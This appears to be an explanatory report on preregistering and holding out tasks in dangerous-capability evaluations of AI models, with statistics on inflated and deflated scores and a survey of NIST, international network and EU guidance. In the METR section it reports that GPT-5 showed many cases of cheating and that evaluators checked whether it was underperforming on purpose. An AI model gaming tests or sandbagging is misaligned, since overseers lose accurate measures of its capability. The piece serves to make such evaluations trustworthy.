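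Thomas and colleagues test a new model on the same questions, rather than the same model on new questions as in a conventional held-out test. This still works as a held-out test because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. Changing the model makes sense here because they use it only as a measuring instrument, and the actual share of AI-written reviews in an archive from 2020 does not depend on which model they use to measure it.

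A danger test is meant to measure a particular model. If the developer has to decide this week whether to release that model, a test of its successor will come too late and answer a different question. A lower score for the successor also would not show that the first score was inflated, because the two models may differ in ability. A decision about today's model therefore requires testing it on new tasks.

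### Twenty set-ups and one threshold

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50% success rate and tests a model on 100 tasks. Its testers try 20 set-ups with different prompts and tools, each with a true success rate of 45%. If the chance errors in the scores are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 54%, and there is a 98% chance that at least one set-up will reach 50%. The developer would almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the model had crossed the threshold. If the developer reran the best-scoring set-up on fresh tasks, the score would average 45%.

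Real setups tend to succeed on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 52%, still above the threshold.

Preregistration can also produce the opposite error. Suppose another team registers a plan to test a different model with a basic prompt and no tools, follows the plan exactly, and gets 30%. Colleagues then spend three weeks improving the scaffold, and the same model scores 55%. Luck cannot explain the difference, because if 20 set-ups all had a true rate of 30%, the best score among them would average only about 39%. The first team was honest, but its score was 25 points too low. That is nearly three times the error from choosing the luckiest of the 20 set-ups, and it could lead the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

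Testers can avoid both errors if they tune as much as they like but on different tasks from those that produce the final score:

1. Divide the tasks at random into a development set and a held-out set, and give the held-out set to someone outside the team.
2. Tune the prompts, tools and scaffold on the development tasks until more work stops raising the score.
3. Register the chosen set-up, the computing budget, the pass mark, and a stopping rule that fixes how many tasks and attempts will count.
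4. Score the model once on the held-out tasks.
5. Report that score along with every other run, including the set-ups that did worse.

Tuning raises the second model's score from 30% to 55%, and the held-out tasks remove the nine points of luck from the first model's score. Testers need a stopping rule because they could otherwise keep adding tasks until they liked the result. If they have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model after 100 tasks, a second look after another 100 raises that chance to about 8%. The full list of runs also shows whether scores were still rising when tuning stopped. If they were, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

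The pass mark should allow for chance too. A model with a true rate of 50% has a 4% chance of solving 41 or fewer of 100 held-out tasks. A developer that wants 95% confidence could therefore register 41% as the highest score that rules out the capability. The table compares this rule with clearing any model that scores below 50%.

| True success rate | Chance of clearing the model if the score must be below 50% | Chance if the score must be 41% or lower |
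|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 45% | 82% | 24% |
| 55% | 13% | 0.3% |

The simple rule would clear the dangerous model about one time in seven. The stricter rule almost never would, but it would fail to clear the 45% model three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of clearing that model with the same confidence, the developer would need about 620 held-out tasks. OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws had 20. A developer with so few tasks can rule out a capability only if the model does very badly on them. Otherwise the developer has to act as though the model might have reached the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

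### What official texts ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary testing practices, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, according to a page on the funding site Manifund where a developer is raising money for a registration tool.

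Nine countries and the European Union run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. According to AISI, the network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance comes close to the protocol above. The network tells evaluators to tune on different data from the data used for the final result, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also tells evaluators to record every setting they tried or discarded.

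Those proportions would leave a 100-task danger test with about 25 tasks for the final score. Ruling out a 50% success rate with 95% confidence would require the model to succeed on at most seven of them. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score that low only about 6% of the time. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. For a test with a pass mark, it makes more sense to calculate how many held-out tasks are needed first and tune on the rest.

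The Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This can expose a badly configured server. But evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer, so they should also check some results that match.

The Network describes preregistration as best practice in its glossary but does not include it in its step-by-step instructions. Under the glossary's definition, evaluators should write, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

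Carro and colleagues explain that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of their models' systemic risks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires these evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means that a score reflects what the testers think it does, rather than, for example, a leaked answer. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the test. Preregistration would help a developer demonstrate internal validity, but none of the three strictly requires it.

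| Text | Status | Tests covered | Relevant advice or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Voluntary | Automated benchmarks | Set criteria in advance |
| The Network's guidance | Voluntary | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Separate tuning and final tasks; record every setting |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Evaluations of systemic risks | Internal and external validity; reproducibility |

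The Network's document excludes uplift trials and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It therefore does not cover AISI's simulated networks or Active Site's laboratory trial, although tests like these provide much of the evidence about cyber and biological thresholds.

### Reporting standards

Even without a registered plan, a detailed report can show readers how much selection was possible. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. The group AI Evaluation Consensus published more general guidance in June 2026. Its head of methodology, David Manheim, discusses unclear reporting and training to the test in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

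*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group developed evaluation guidance by consulting the public and using the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers between rounds. Under the guidance, evaluators would adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. This is evidence of what experts consider good practice, but a Delphi study does not test whether following the practices makes results more accurate.

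Published results fall far short of any such standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party published a score. Where several organizations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

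These gaps make selection hard to detect. Readers who do not know the prompt or the settings cannot tell whether a developer published the score from its first attempt or its twentieth, and they usually have no second score to compare it with.

According to the Manifund page, Evaluation Cards has a field for preregistration, which was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. This does not prove that nobody preregisters, because Reuel and colleagues collect information from published documents and leave commitments made before a test to separate registries.

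### METR's checklist for GPT-5

A complete list of test runs still leaves out details of training that only the developer knows. If a developer trained its model on hundreds of tasks very similar to the held-out ones, or trained it to fail at them, even a carefully preregistered test would give a misleading score.

METR tried to address this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 before release in 2025. It gave OpenAI a new "assurance checklist" to answer, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. METR also used AI to read the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating.

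A checklist is weak because the evaluator has to trust the company's answers. But a company would suffer more from being caught in a false answer than from the discovery of a fact nobody had asked about. The checklist would be stronger if the company published its answers and an outside auditor checked some of them against internal records.

### Proving that the plan came first

A developer could write its plan after seeing the results and claim to have written it before. As a precaution, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of language models, saved its predictions with a date and a hash in its own project repository, and it states that it did not use an outside registry. Whoever controls a repository can usually alter its dates.

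In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one set of test rules entered the repository 18 seconds before the main run began, and the software recorded in the results the version of the rules it used. This links the run to the rules, but someone could still have deleted an earlier run.

With PRML, the tool on Manifund, the evaluator fills in a nine-field file before the test. The tool computes a hash of the file, and an independent authority stamps the hash with the time. Anyone can later check that the file has not changed. The tool's maker claims only that this proves when the criteria existed, not that the result is right. PRML does not yet have a standard way to link a plan to the run that followed.

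A time stamp alone would not stop a developer from registering five plans with different pass marks and revealing only the plan whose mark its model met. A public registry could prevent this by showing how many plans each developer had filed. An outside body could rule out secret trial runs by keeping the held-out tasks and using them only after the plan was filed. NIST already tests models on hidden data in other fields, and its *FAQs* describe a voluntary program that starts with quantum dots, genomics and video.

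Many evaluators do not publish a pass mark. PRML's maker read 29 case studies from a testing program in Singapore that asks participants to publish their thresholds. The maker could work out the decision rule in only three of them. The maker has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but has published the assessment of each document.

### Objections to registration

Developers have good reason to keep parts of a test plan secret. Tasks about weapons could help an attacker, and any published task may end up in a later model's training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends different levels of disclosure. The public would get the purpose, method, limitations and confidence intervals. Trusted bodies such as government institutes could get sensitive details, and the developer would learn about its model's weaknesses. *Frontier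 AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety practices. Auditors with access to confidential evidence could check a registered plan without publishing it. A developer can usually publish the pass mark, the computing budget and the number of attempts without revealing any of the tasks.

Plans can also be too rigid. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. Testers often discover a fault only after they begin, as Hong and colleagues did when one pass mark in their laboratory trial proved unreachable. Testers should be free to change the plan if they explain the changes and, where possible, make them before seeing which result the changes favor. If held-out tasks are faulty, testers can report the scores with and without them and repeat the test on spare tasks.

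Evidence from outside the preregistered plan should count more when it shows a dangerous capability than when it suggests the capability is absent. If a model breaks into a hardened system during an unplanned run, that success still counts and the developer should act on it. An unplanned analysis that makes a dangerous result disappear deserves much less trust, and the developer should have to run a new held-out test before using it to rule out a capability.

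The extra work preregistration requires is a more serious problem than its rigidity. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can make researchers more stressed and projects longer, though researchers who have used it recommend it overall. It also notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration. For a danger test, writing the plan takes much less work than making hundreds of good held-out tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out collections, which would let several companies share the cost. Each new test makes the collection slightly less reliable, although limiting feedback, as Thresholdout does, can slow this down.

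The same work recommends that developers register the smallest rate of harm that a test should be able to detect. They could then tell before the final run whether the test was too small. With only 25 held-out tasks, for example, a developer would have almost no chance of ruling out a capability close to the threshold.

Release deadlines pressure developers to stop tuning early. Developers can do much of the work before a model is ready by writing the plan and the draft report, building the scaffold on the previous model, and arranging for someone outside the team to hold the tasks. They will still need time to adapt the set-up, because prompts and tools that suited the old model may not get the best from the new one. The final run may take only days, but nobody can know in advance how long tuning will keep helping.

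A developer can preregister what it will do if time runs out during a capability test. For example, it could commit to applying the stronger safeguards until the test is finished, and to not claiming that it has ruled out a capability while development scores are still rising. It would then lose customers or convenience by rushing an evaluation, which gives it a reason to start earlier. The plan should also list the changes that require a new test, such as a better scaffold or a larger computing budget, because earlier scores don't measure what the model can do with them.
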